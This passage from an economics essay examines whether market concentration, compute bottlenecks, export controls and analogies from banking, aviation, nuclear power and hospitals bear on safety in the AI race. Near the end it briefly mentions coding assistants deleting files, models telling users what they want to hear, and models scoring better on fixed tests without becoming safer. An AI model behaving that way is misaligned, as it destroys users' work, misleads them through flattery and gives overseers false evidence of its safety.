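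These figures count models, so they overstate how often one company overtook another. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models includes both o3 and o3-pro, which OpenAI released within months of each other. The top model would change about as often under a monopolist that regularly improved its own product. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led in mid-2024, but the company didn't regain first place until Fable 5 in 2026, according to ProPakistani.

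The small gaps between companies are better evidence of close rivalry. Fable 5 scored 161, against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence range of about ten points for another recent model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a one-point difference doesn't show which model was better. Epoch AI also finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, one point is less than four weeks of progress.

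A lead that small gives a developer a strong reason to hurry, but it also means the leader would give up little by letting its rival catch up. If the leader slowed to half speed and its rival did not, the rival would catch up in under eight weeks. Both could then continue at a slower pace if each expected the other to show restraint.

They would also have to consider developers further behind. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. If the American developers worked at half speed and the Chinese ones kept to full speed, a seven-month lead would disappear in fourteen months. After that, the American developers could no longer keep the most capable model below the safety threshold by holding back their own.

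## Could a dominant compute supplier slow the race?

A company that sold chips to both American and Chinese AI developers could slow them all, whereas American developers can't slow their Chinese competitors by holding back their own models. Economists call an input a bottleneck if every competitor needs it and only one firm or very few can supply it. The owner of a bottleneck in AI computing could raise prices, sell fewer chips than customers order, attach safety conditions to its sales, or refuse to supply some developers. Using this power to slow the race would be difficult because the developers racing hardest also buy the most chips.

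### What restraint would cost the supplier

Suppose demand for computing is P = 100 − Q and computing costs nothing to supply. A monopolist charges 50, sells 50 units and earns 2,500. If it raised its price to 60 to slow its customers down, it would sell 40 units and earn 2,400. That would cut computing by 20 percent and its profit by only 4 percent. Halving computing, to 25 units, would cut its profit by 25 percent.

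A supplier also has a reason for restraint that developers lack. In Gan's model, developers keep racing mainly for the prize of commercial leadership, but a company that sells to all of them earns money whoever wins. A catastrophe would end its profits whichever developer caused it. If the supplier is worth $4 trillion and earns $200 billion a year, giving up 4 percent of its profit would cost $8 billion a year, which is worthwhile if it lowers the annual risk of catastrophe by at least 0.2 percentage points. The supplier would still ignore the harm to everyone else, and it would show this restraint only if its managers believed in the danger.

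If rivals supply the 10 units that the monopolist withholds, however, the price goes back to 50. The monopolist then earns 2,000 instead of 2,500, and the race doesn't slow. Nvidia has this problem because Google and Amazon design their own processors. TSMC is less exposed because it makes chips for Nvidia and for most of Nvidia's competitors.

Safety conditions have the same weakness, because a developer that dislikes them can buy from a supplier that doesn't impose them. They are also hard for a chipmaker to enforce, because it has little control over a processor after delivery. A cloud company can cut off a customer that breaks its terms.

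### Is there only one monopoly profit?

A bottleneck owner might also favour one developer over the rest. Foreclosure means denying rivals or customers an input, or worsening its terms, to weaken competition. Courts long assumed that monopolists did this to extend their power into a second market. In the 1970s Robert Bork, Richard Posner and others in the Chicago School argued that only one monopoly profit was available, and that the bottleneck owner could already collect it.

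Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, set out the argument. Suppose each unit of an AI service needs one unit of computing and developers have no other costs. If they compete fiercely, they sell the service at the price they pay for computing. The supplier charges them 50, they sell 50 units, and the supplier earns 2,500, which is as much as it could earn by owning every developer. It could even lose money by excluding some of them, since a developer with a better or different product brings in customers that the others can't. On this view, a chip monopolist has no reason to favour one developer.

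One exception is tying, which means selling one product only together with another. Michael Whinston proved in 1990 that tying can shut competitors out of a second market if entering it involves fixed costs and competition there is imperfect (Garces, 2012, *An Introduction to Whinston’s Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion by M.D. Whinston*). For example, a maker of networking equipment might need to supply 50,000 of the 100,000 systems sold each year to cover its fixed costs. If a chip monopolist ties its own networking equipment to 80,000 of those systems, the other company can't survive on the remaining 20,000.

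Economists disagree about how much of the Chicago argument still holds. Elhauge (2009), in *Tying, Bundled Discounts, and the Death of the Single Monopoly Profit Theory*, argues that tying generally raises monopoly profits and harms consumers even when it closes off little of the second market. Seabright (2009) replied that the theory holds up better than Elhauge allowed. For the AI race, the dispute mostly concerns which companies sell networking equipment and software. Another exception, which Rey and Tirole develop, bears directly on how much computing power developers get.

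### Selling to one developer and then to its rivals

The single-profit argument assumes that the supplier can stick to its plan, which is hard if it negotiates with each customer in private. Suppose two developers buy computing in advance and then sell all the output it can produce. The supplier would like to sell each of them 25 units for 1,250, the revenue those units earn at a price of 50.

Once one developer has agreed, however, the supplier and the other developer can both gain if that other developer takes 37.5 units instead of 25. The market price falls to 37.5, but the second developer's sales bring in 1,406. That is 156 more than it would get from selling 25 units, and it can share the difference with the supplier. The developer that signed first paid 1,250 for units that now bring in only 938.

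A developer that expects this won't pay 1,250. The supplier then sells 33 units to each developer at 33 per unit and earns 2,222. The problem gets worse with more customers.

| Competing developers | Computing sold | Price | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 67 | 33 | 2,222 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 91 | 9 | 826 |

A chip monopolist with several rival customers may therefore supply far more computing power than a textbook monopolist would, and slow the race far less. Its problem resembles the one Coase described, in which a monopolist's later sales reduce the value of what it has already sold.

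The result depends on what each developer believes about its rival's contract. In the table, a developer that receives an unexpected offer assumes that its rival's contract hasn't changed. If it assumed instead that the rival had received the same offer, the supplier could hold its sales to 50 units. In an experiment by Martin and colleagues that Rey and Tirole describe, players' beliefs fell between these two assumptions, and output under secret contracts was often, but not always, above the monopoly level.

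Supplying only one developer solves the supplier's problem. It can sign an exclusive contract, or merge with a developer and refuse to supply the others. Either way it sells 50 units and earns the full 2,500. The race then has less computing and fewer competitors, and both reduce the danger in many of the models discussed earlier. But a supplier that owns a developer also has a stake in who wins, so it loses the neutrality that gave it a reason for restraint. The excluded developers may also find other chips.

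Google's sales to a rival show how incomplete foreclosure can be. Google designs processors and trains its own leading models, yet in October 2025 it agreed to give Anthropic access to up to a million of those processors. Rey and Tirole's analysis suggests one reason, which is that an integrated company may do better to sell a competitor a limited amount if the competitor can turn to another supplier, even one with inferior products. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it gains from the sale as both a supplier and a shareholder.

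A visible limit on capacity also helps the supplier, because customers know that it can't flood the market. While the foundries are full, Nvidia can promise a developer that chips will stay scarce without having to limit its own sales. Nvidia would again be tempted to supply everyone when TSMC's new factories opened.

### Several bottlenecks in a row

Nvidia is one of several companies whose products an AI data centre needs. In 1838 the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot considered a similar case, in which one monopolist sold copper and another sold zinc to the makers of brass. *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022) traces the modern theory of such markets to this example.

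Suppose demand for complete AI servers is P = 100 − Q, and each server needs one chip and one set of memory, which cost nothing to make. A company that owns both charges 50 for the pair and sells 50 pairs. If separate companies own them and memory is priced at m, the chipmaker earns most by charging (100 − m)/2. The memory maker faces the same choice, so each charges about 33. The pair then costs about 67, and customers buy only about 33. Together the two companies earn about 2,222, less than the 2,500 a single owner would earn, because each company, when raising its price, ignores the sales the other loses.

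With n separate owners, the total price is 100n/(n + 1). If fabrication is a third bottleneck, the price rises to 75 and sales drop to 25. The outcome is worse still when the companies set their prices in turn, each adding its own to the last. Two companies then charge 75 in total, and three charge 87.5 and sell 12.5.

So a merger of TSMC, Nvidia and a memory monopolist could double the supply of computing, from 25 units to 50. Someone who wanted to slow the race by making computing more expensive should prefer that these companies stay separate. A merger between makers of the same product reduces supply instead, and a single concentration index doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of merger.

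The real effect is probably smaller than this arithmetic suggests. Spulber (2016), in *Complementary Monopolies and Bargaining*, finds that the effect disappears when suppliers negotiate contracts instead of posting prices. In his model, each supplier first offers a maximum quantity and then bargains with every buyer over the price, and customers get the same 50 units that a single owner would sell. (Spulber acknowledges research funding from Qualcomm, a chip company that also licenses patents.) Large buyers of wafers and memory do negotiate contracts. Competition among the three main memory makers also limits what each can add to the price.

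During a shortage, separate ownership matters even less. If the foundries can make only enough chips for 25 servers, customers will pay 75 per server whoever owns the bottlenecks, and the suppliers can compete only over their shares of that 75. Memory prices rose sixfold in 2026 while Nvidia and TSMC barely changed their prices, which suggests that the memory makers were taking a growing share.

### When dearer computing makes AI safer

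Less computing doesn't necessarily mean more safety, because developers need computing for safety research as well. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide the computing they buy between performance and safety. A developer with better performance relative to its rivals is more likely to win the race, and a disaster harms them all. The two outputs are

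performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × (performance)^−θ

Safety here is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly each output grows with computing, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. When the developers are identical, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller.

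Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a price increase makes each developer cut both uses of computing by three-quarters. Performance halves, and so does the contribution of safety research. If θ is 2, a system with half the performance is four times as easy to make safe. The odds of avoiding disaster therefore double from 4:1 to 8:1, and the chance rises from 80 to 89 percent. If θ is 0.5, the drop in performance improves the odds by only 41 percent, which doesn't make up for the lost research, and the chance falls to 74 percent.

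Whether a chip monopolist's high prices make AI safer therefore depends on θ, and nobody has a good estimate of θ for the most advanced systems. Jensen and colleagues point out that there is much less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. A higher price looks more attractive to someone who thinks each new generation of AI will be much harder to control than the last.

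A supplier could also charge developers different prices. In the model, if one developer's price falls towards zero while its rival's stays the same, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100 percent. The favoured developer is so far ahead that it can devote its cheap computing to safety. This result assumes that the developer's only gain from reaching powerful AI sooner is beating its rival. A smaller discount can make disaster more likely, because the developer uses it to compete harder.

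When one developer is better at turning computing into performance, which one to favour again depends on θ. If θ is fairly high, a discount for the stronger developer is safer because it eases the competitive pressure on that developer. At very high values, no discount is best. If θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, favouring the weaker one is safer because a wider gap would push the weaker developer to cut corners.

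Jensen and colleagues find that favouring the more cautious developer often backfires. Suppose one developer expects to lose twice as much from a disaster as its rival does. If the supplier gives the cautious developer a discount, the reckless one may cut its safety spending to keep up, by more than the cautious one can offset. A discount for the reckless developer can be safer, because the reckless developer then feels less pressure and the cautious one won't sacrifice as much safety in response. If the developers disagree instead about how hard safety is to achieve, favouring the more worried one reliably helps only when the disagreement is large and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

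These findings come from solving the model for many sets of input values, not from mathematical proofs. Still, they are evidence against offering a modest reward to the developer with the best safety record, which is the safety condition a chip supplier could most easily afford.

### Who pays for safety along the chain

A supplier can also make its own product safer, and its customers may then spend less on safety themselves. Tsoy (2026) examines this in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, where one developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates a fee with each business. Each business can pay for further training and bears the cost if the model gives a customer bad advice.

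Competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can take customers from its rivals. Those customers add to the agency's profit but not to the industry's total. Tsoy's formulas imply that if five businesses sell fairly similar products, and accident costs halve whenever the amount of safety data doubles, each business aims for about 53 percent more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit. With two businesses, the excess is 15 percent.

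Even so, more competition can mean less safety. When five businesses compete instead of two, each earns less and so has less to protect. In the same example, each of the five aims for about 17 percent less safety data than each of the two.

The developer, by contrast, may spend too little on safety. Suppose $10 million of extra safety training would save five businesses $4 million each. If negotiations give the developer only 40 percent of that $20 million benefit, it gets $8 million and doesn't invest. The businesses would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but this doesn't happen when they negotiate fees separately. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards raise investment, though very strict ones could drive the developer out of the market.

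The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, and its supplier sells a language model rather than chips. Chipmakers would probably be underpaid in the same way as that supplier. A chip that let outsiders verify how a developer was using it could benefit every developer that wanted an agreement to slow down, but the chipmaker would collect only part of that benefit.

### Nvidia's choices

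Chips have been scarce for years, so Nvidia has been able to choose its customers. In 2023 it invested $100 million in CoreWeave, then a small cloud company, which obtained large numbers of H100s while bigger companies were waiting for theirs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in February 2024 that the company allocated its chips fairly. The same month, the head of Groq, a competing chip start-up, told the *Wall Street Journal* that customers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to its rivals.

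Nvidia had a commercial reason to help small cloud companies, since supplying them makes it less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, large customers that are designing their own chips. This also makes it easier for new developers to get computing power, and in most models of the race, additional developers increase the danger.

Nvidia has also used its money to keep its customers buying. In September 2025 it agreed to buy any capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion that runs until April 2032. It also announced plans that month to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built data centres with Nvidia's chips, and in November it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. A supplier with stakes in competing developers has less reason to care which of them wins. But these investments pay for more computing, so Nvidia has been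 using its position to speed up the race.

Competition authorities have looked mainly for foreclosure. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm's chip designs to hold back the many competitors that license them. Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later, so no court decided the question. In a June 2024 opinion on the whole industry, the French competition authority warned about developers' dependence on Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. It didn't find that Nvidia had broken the law.

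The European Commission concluded in December 2024 that Nvidia probably held a dominant position in graphics processors for data centres. It still approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for sharing processors among tasks, partly because customers had other software to choose from. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced, with few details, a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated competition law and the conditions of its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Those conditions required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and barred it from tying its chips to Mellanox's equipment.

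These cases suggest that a dominant supplier would face legal trouble if it restricted supply to slow AI development, since refusing to sell to a developer it considered reckless could look much like foreclosure. None of them shows that Nvidia did this. Rules against discrimination, though meant to protect developers, could also leave them all with less computing. In Rey and Tirole's model, a supplier that must offer every buyer the same terms can no longer make secret deals with one developer at another's expense. This lets it commit to limiting output, so it sells 50 units instead of 67.

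Nvidia and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Gan, the accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits but does not address how fast anyone develops AI.

### When a government controls the supply

Unlike a chip supplier, a government doesn't depend on chip sales for its income, and its export restrictions can bind every seller in the country. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped American companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. Nvidia responded with slower versions, including the H800, until the government restricted those too a year later. Nvidia then designed the still weaker H20. When the government began requiring licences for that chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. Few companies would accept such a loss voluntarily. The following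 month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure.

The controls slowed Chinese developers but did not stop them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. It is hard to tell how much of Chinese models' seven-month lag comes from the controls, because Chinese developers also have less money and started later.

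These controls are meant to keep the United States ahead, not to slow the race as a whole. While chip factories are running at full capacity, a ban can even speed up the leaders. If 20 of every 100 chips would have gone to China, a complete ban leaves everyone else with 100 chips instead of 80, or 25 percent more. Over several years the effect could reverse, since lower sales give chipmakers less reason to expand. A ban also gives China more reason to develop its own chips, which would weaken later controls.

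Jensen and colleagues' model helps to explain when such a policy might improve safety. Making computing more expensive for one developer gives its rival an advantage, much as a discount for the rival would. A leader with an overwhelming advantage could concentrate on safety. But if the advantage is moderate, the follower may cut corners to catch up while the leader still feels it has to hurry. A lead of seven months seems closer to the moderate case.

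Governments can also acquire a financial interest in chip sales. In August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there if the government received 25 percent. At that rate, blocking $10 billion of chip sales would cost the government $2.5 billion. This is small beside the federal budget, but the government, like Nvidia, still earns more when more chips are sold.

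A government that wanted to slow the whole race would have to restrict its own developers too. The United States could do this through data-centre permits or limits on large training runs, but it would give up part of the lead that its export controls protect. Other governments also control parts of the supply chain. Since 2019 the Dutch government has refused to license exports of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and Taiwan and South Korea could restrict wafers and memory. Any of them could interrupt the growth of computing without the others' consent.

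## Do firms with market power run safer operations in other industries?

Protection from rivals, whether through a merger, scarce chips or export controls, makes AI safer only if the protected developer then takes more care. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether it would. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by about 100 experts, noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and drew on economic theory and other industries instead.

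Later work hasn't filled the gap, and nobody seems to have measured how an AI developer's safety spending changes when it gains or loses a rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster ones, but finds little evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term. Tsoy's analysis of the supply chain is theoretical, and Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment used volunteers. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, had seen competition push harmful products onto the market in the car and chemical industries, and expected stronger pressure in AI because the winner may take everything. Other industries have long enough records to test such opinions.

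### Banks with something to lose

Banking is the closest parallel to AI. A bank failure, like an AI accident, hurts many people besides the company's owners, and governments have often limited competition between banks in the hope of making them safer.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why American deposit insurance had worked well for most of 50 years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. The insurance had given banks an incentive to take risks since the 1930s, because insured depositors had no reason to avoid a reckless bank and the insurer covered much of the losses while the bank kept the gains. Keeley argued that limits on competition had discouraged risk-taking by making a bank's charter, or licence, very valuable, since a bank that failed would lose it. As competition grew, charters lost value and banks took more risk.

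Suppose riskier lending adds $100 million to a bank's expected profit this year but also raises its chance of failing by 10 percentage points. If the bank's future profits are worth $2 billion, the extra risk costs it an expected $200 million, so it lends carefully. If new competitors cut the value of those profits to $500 million, the expected cost falls to $50 million, and the riskier lending becomes worthwhile for the bank.

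*Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (1988), an earlier version of the paper, describes the sample of 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that banks with a high market value relative to their assets held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that the depositors with most to lose considered them safer. But good management can also raise a bank's market value, and good managers may avoid bad loans however many competitors the bank has.

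Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence on competition and bank risk "mixed" and argued that market power could make banks riskier, because higher loan rates can lead borrowers to take more risk. For example, a business that borrows $1 million might choose between a safe project that returns $1.2 million and a risky one that has a 70 percent chance of returning $1.25 million and otherwise returns nothing. At 5 percent interest, the safe project leaves the business $150,000 after repaying the loan and the risky one leaves $140,000 on average, so it chooses the safe project. At 12 percent, the safe project leaves $80,000 and the risky one $91,000 on average, so it chooses the risky project, and the bank loses its money if that project fails.

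In 2010 David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo combined the two arguments. Higher interest rates cause more defaults, but they also bring in more money from the borrowers who repay, which helps the bank absorb its losses. The table shows how the two effects can interact for a bank that has made 100 loans of $1 million each, owes its depositors $103 million, and recovers nothing from borrowers who default.

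| Market | Interest rate | Defaults | Bank collects | Left after paying depositors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many banks | 6 percent | 3 | $102.8 million | −$0.2 million |
| A few banks | 10 percent | 4 | $105.6 million | $2.6 million |
| One bank | 14 percent | 11 | $101.5 million | −$1.5 million |

The risk of failure in their model can therefore fall when the first competitors join a monopolist and rise again once there are many. In AI, the counterpart of the borrower might be a customer who switches to a cheaper model with weaker safeguards because of a monopolist's high prices. That seems a smaller problem than a wave of bad loans, because the monopolist doesn't lose its own money when another developer's model fails. Keeley's side of the argument applies more directly to AI.

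### Testing the bank theories

*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) compares late nineteenth-century American towns with populations just above and just below 6,000. Founding a national bank took twice as much capital in a town above that line, so entry became harder when a census showed that a town had grown past it. The comparison is unusually clean because the rules for existing banks stayed the same, and there was no central bank, deposit insurance or prospect of a bailout to complicate it.

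In a 2019 draft, Carlson and colleagues estimated that existing banks were about 5 percentage points less likely to fail over the next ten years where entry had become harder. These banks also held more capital relative to their assets. But their lending grew 13 to 15 percentage points more slowly, compared with average growth of about 27 percent, and their towns had lower farm output per person. The size of the effect on failures is uncertain because only about 4 percent of all the banks failed.

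The protected banks slowed their lending as soon as the census appeared, before new rivals would have had time to enter. The effect was also similar in towns where the number of banks never changed. Protection from future rivals therefore affected lending independently of how many rivals a bank already had, so a concentration index based on current market shares would not have captured this cause.

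In *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023) reached a similar conclusion about individual banks. They found that stronger competition materially raised risk by cutting profits and charter values and pushing banks into less traditional services.

*Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal, 2005) found the opposite pattern among about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and among banks in 134 less industrialised countries from 1993 to 2004. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets earned higher profits but were closer to failure. They also put less of their money into loans. These comparisons are weaker evidence of causation than the census test, because a fragile banking system can itself lead to mergers and leave fewer banks.

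Havránek and Žigraiová (2015), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the average effect of competition on bank stability was close to zero, even after correcting for moderate publication bias. Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2020), in *Another Look at 'Bank Competition and Financial Stability'*, repeated the analysis and got the same result from 35 further studies. Competition may still matter, because the average would also be near zero if competition made banks safer in some countries and riskier in others, or if the relationship were U-shaped. But the pooled estimates are evidence against a general rule that protecting firms from competition makes them careful.

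### Too big to fail

Keeley's argument holds only if a reckless bank loses its future profits, but a government may rescue a bank whose failure would damage the whole economy. In 1984 the American government rescued Continental Illinois, then the country's seventh-largest bank, and the Comptroller of the Currency told Congress that regulators would not let the 11 largest banks fail. Concentration can therefore remove the caution that protected profits create, because a bank large enough to expect a rescue has less reason to fear failure.

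A guarantee can also make a bank more cautious, since cheaper funding raises its future profits and gives it more to lose. In a 2011 study of banks in wealthy countries, Reint Gropp, Hendrik Hakenes and Isabel Schnabel found no sign that guarantees made protected banks riskier, except where the state owned them outright. But the protected banks' competitors took much more risk. Gropp and other co-authors later studied German savings banks that lost their state guarantees after a 2001 decision. These banks then cut off their riskiest borrowers, which suggests that the guarantees had encouraged risky lending.

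The *International AI Safety Report* raises the same concern about AI companies on which critical services depend, but acknowledges that the evidence on rescues is mixed. If hospitals and payment systems all ran on one developer's models, a government might pay that developer's debts after an accident to keep those services running. The bank research also suggests that smaller developers without such a guarantee might take more risks to keep up.

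### Airlines and nuclear reactors

Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and near misses, and the link was strongest among smaller carriers. This supports the idea that companies short of money cut back on safety, but high profits are not the same as market power, since a well-run airline with many competitors can earn more than a badly run monopoly.

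The American government stopped controlling airline fares and routes after 1978, and competition increased sharply. But the fatal accident rate kept falling, as aircraft improved and federal safety rules stayed in force. Peter Madsen's *Perils and Profits* (2013) also complicates Rose's result. He found that American airlines had the most accidents and incidents when their profits were close to their targets, perhaps because a small saving on safety could then decide whether they met the target. A highly profitable company with demanding investors could be tempted to make the same saving.

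Around 2000, electricity reforms in the United States led price-regulated utilities to sell about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some politicians feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared these reactors with those that the utilities kept, using records of workers' radiation exposure and of events such as unplanned shutdowns and fires. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

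The new owners had a strong reason to avoid minor faults. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million in revenue each day it is idle, whereas a utility with regulated prices could often recover such costs from its customers. In 2012 Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated that the reforms and the mergers that accompanied them improved the reactors' operating performance by about 10 percent, mainly by reducing the time they were out of service.

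Those mergers make it hard to tell whether competition or concentration caused the improvement. The new owners sold electricity in more competitive markets, but a few specialist companies also ended up running a larger share of the reactors, and could apply at one plant what they had learned at another. The data also provide little evidence about catastrophes, because no American reactor melted down during the period. Fewer small faults probably make a meltdown less likely, but a company could prevent the faults that cost it money every month and still neglect a danger that might never appear during its managers' careers.

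### When customers want a lenient inspector

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits, and drivers choose which garage to use. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Thomas Hubbard had earlier found that drivers in California were about 30 percent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

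Car owners can tell how strict an emissions test is, but they prefer a lenient one because other people breathe the exhaust. A garage with a monopoly could fail a polluting car without losing business, so it would have one less reason to be lenient, though it might still take a bribe.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, tested a different solution. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this for a random group of the 473 plants they studied. They assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants went on to pollute less.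 This didn't require changing the number of competing auditors. Anyone designing outside audits of AI developers must also decide who picks and pays the auditor.

### Hospitals under fixed prices

If the price is fixed, a hospital can attract patients only by offering something better. Suppose a government pays $10,000 for an operation that costs $8,000 to perform, and a hospital can spend $500,000 on better care. If this draws 300 patients from other hospitals, the hospital earns $600,000 after the cost of their operations, which is more than it spent on better care. A hospital with no others nearby may gain no extra patients and so not recover the $500,000.

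Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan reported in 2000 that elderly American heart attack patients in the most concentrated hospital markets were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the least concentrated ones. The public Medicare programme paid for these patients' care at set rates. Gautam Gowrisankaran and Robert Town, however, found in 2003 that competition for Medicare patients around Los Angeles was associated with higher death rates, which could happen if the set rates were too low to make those patients worth attracting.

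England has tried hospital competition twice, with opposite effects on heart attack deaths. In the 1990s hospitals competed on price and quality for contracts with local health authorities, but nobody published their death rates. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage (2008) found that competition shortened waiting times, which the buyers could see, but increased deaths from heart attacks. From 2006 the government fixed prices, published more information and let patients choose their hospital. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) estimated that, under this system, hospital markets with a 10 percent lower concentration index had about 3 percent fewer heart attack deaths.

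Critics of this research point out that ambulances usually take heart attack patients to the nearest hospital, so patients don't choose one by its death rate. The researchers treat these deaths as a sign of how well a hospital is run in general. Even so, the contrast between the two reforms is striking, because the same health service had more deaths under competition and then fewer after prices and information changed.

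### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus make almost all large passenger jets. In 2018, Boeing delivered 806 aircraft and Airbus delivered 800. New competitors need many years and billions of dollars to enter the market. If high concentration were enough to make firms patient, both companies should have had plenty of time to work on safety.

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with more efficient engines. The following July, American Airlines, which had long bought from Boeing, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. Boeing dropped the idea of designing a new aircraft and in August 2011 launched the 737 MAX, which put larger engines on an airframe from the 1960s. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft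 had two.

Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The final report by the Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee, published in September 2020, described tremendous financial pressure on Boeing to compete with the A320neo, which led to efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots, which gave Boeing a reason to play down the new software. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic.

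The crashes had other causes besides rivalry. Indonesian investigators also blamed the maintenance of Lion Air's aircraft and the way its crew handled the emergency. The House report criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for leaving much of the certification work to Boeing employees, though an advisory committee set up by the transportation secretary judged the FAA's certification system effective overall. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX might have 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it, but the agency didn't ground the aircraft until after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

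Airlines couldn't quickly punish Boeing by switching to Airbus, which had sold its production years ahead. Airbus delivered 863 aircraft in 2019 and Boeing only 380, but Boeing kept most of its MAX orders. The duopoly therefore had two weaknesses. Each firm feared losing large orders to the other before a sale, and airlines had no alternative supplier afterwards. Aghion's theory of closely matched firms predicts this. The case doesn't show that a third manufacturer would have made the MAX safer, since Boeing would have had one more competitor to keep up with.

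In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had failed to refit four bolts. The FAA then imposed a slower pace that market concentration had not produced, capping 737 MAX production at 38 a month until October 2025, when it raised the limit to 42.

### What decides whether protection leads to care

Drug companies also gain from getting to market quickly, yet they don't usually race to sell untested products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) attributes this to regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces, which make companies pay for more of the harm their unsafe products cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also accepts that liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can offset competitive pressure. Whether more competition makes AI safer or less safe should therefore depend on much more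 than the number of developers.

Competition is most likely to improve safety when buyers can see how safe a product is and want that safety for themselves. It should therefore reduce everyday faults, such as a coding assistant deleting files, as it seems to have reduced deaths in English hospitals after 2006. It is less likely to reduce the risk that a developer loses control of its next model, because customers can't see how large that risk is. For some other risks, customers may prefer the less safe product, as drivers of polluting cars prefer lenient emissions tests. Filters that block dangerous requests also block some legitimate ones, so a paying customer may choose the developer with the looser filter. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* considered competition a major reason why models tell users what they want to hear.

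Published safety scores would make some of the risk visible, but developers might improve on the published tests and neglect everything else. England's first reform shows that this can happen when buyers see only part of quality. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that a model can often do better on a fixed test without becoming any safer in use.

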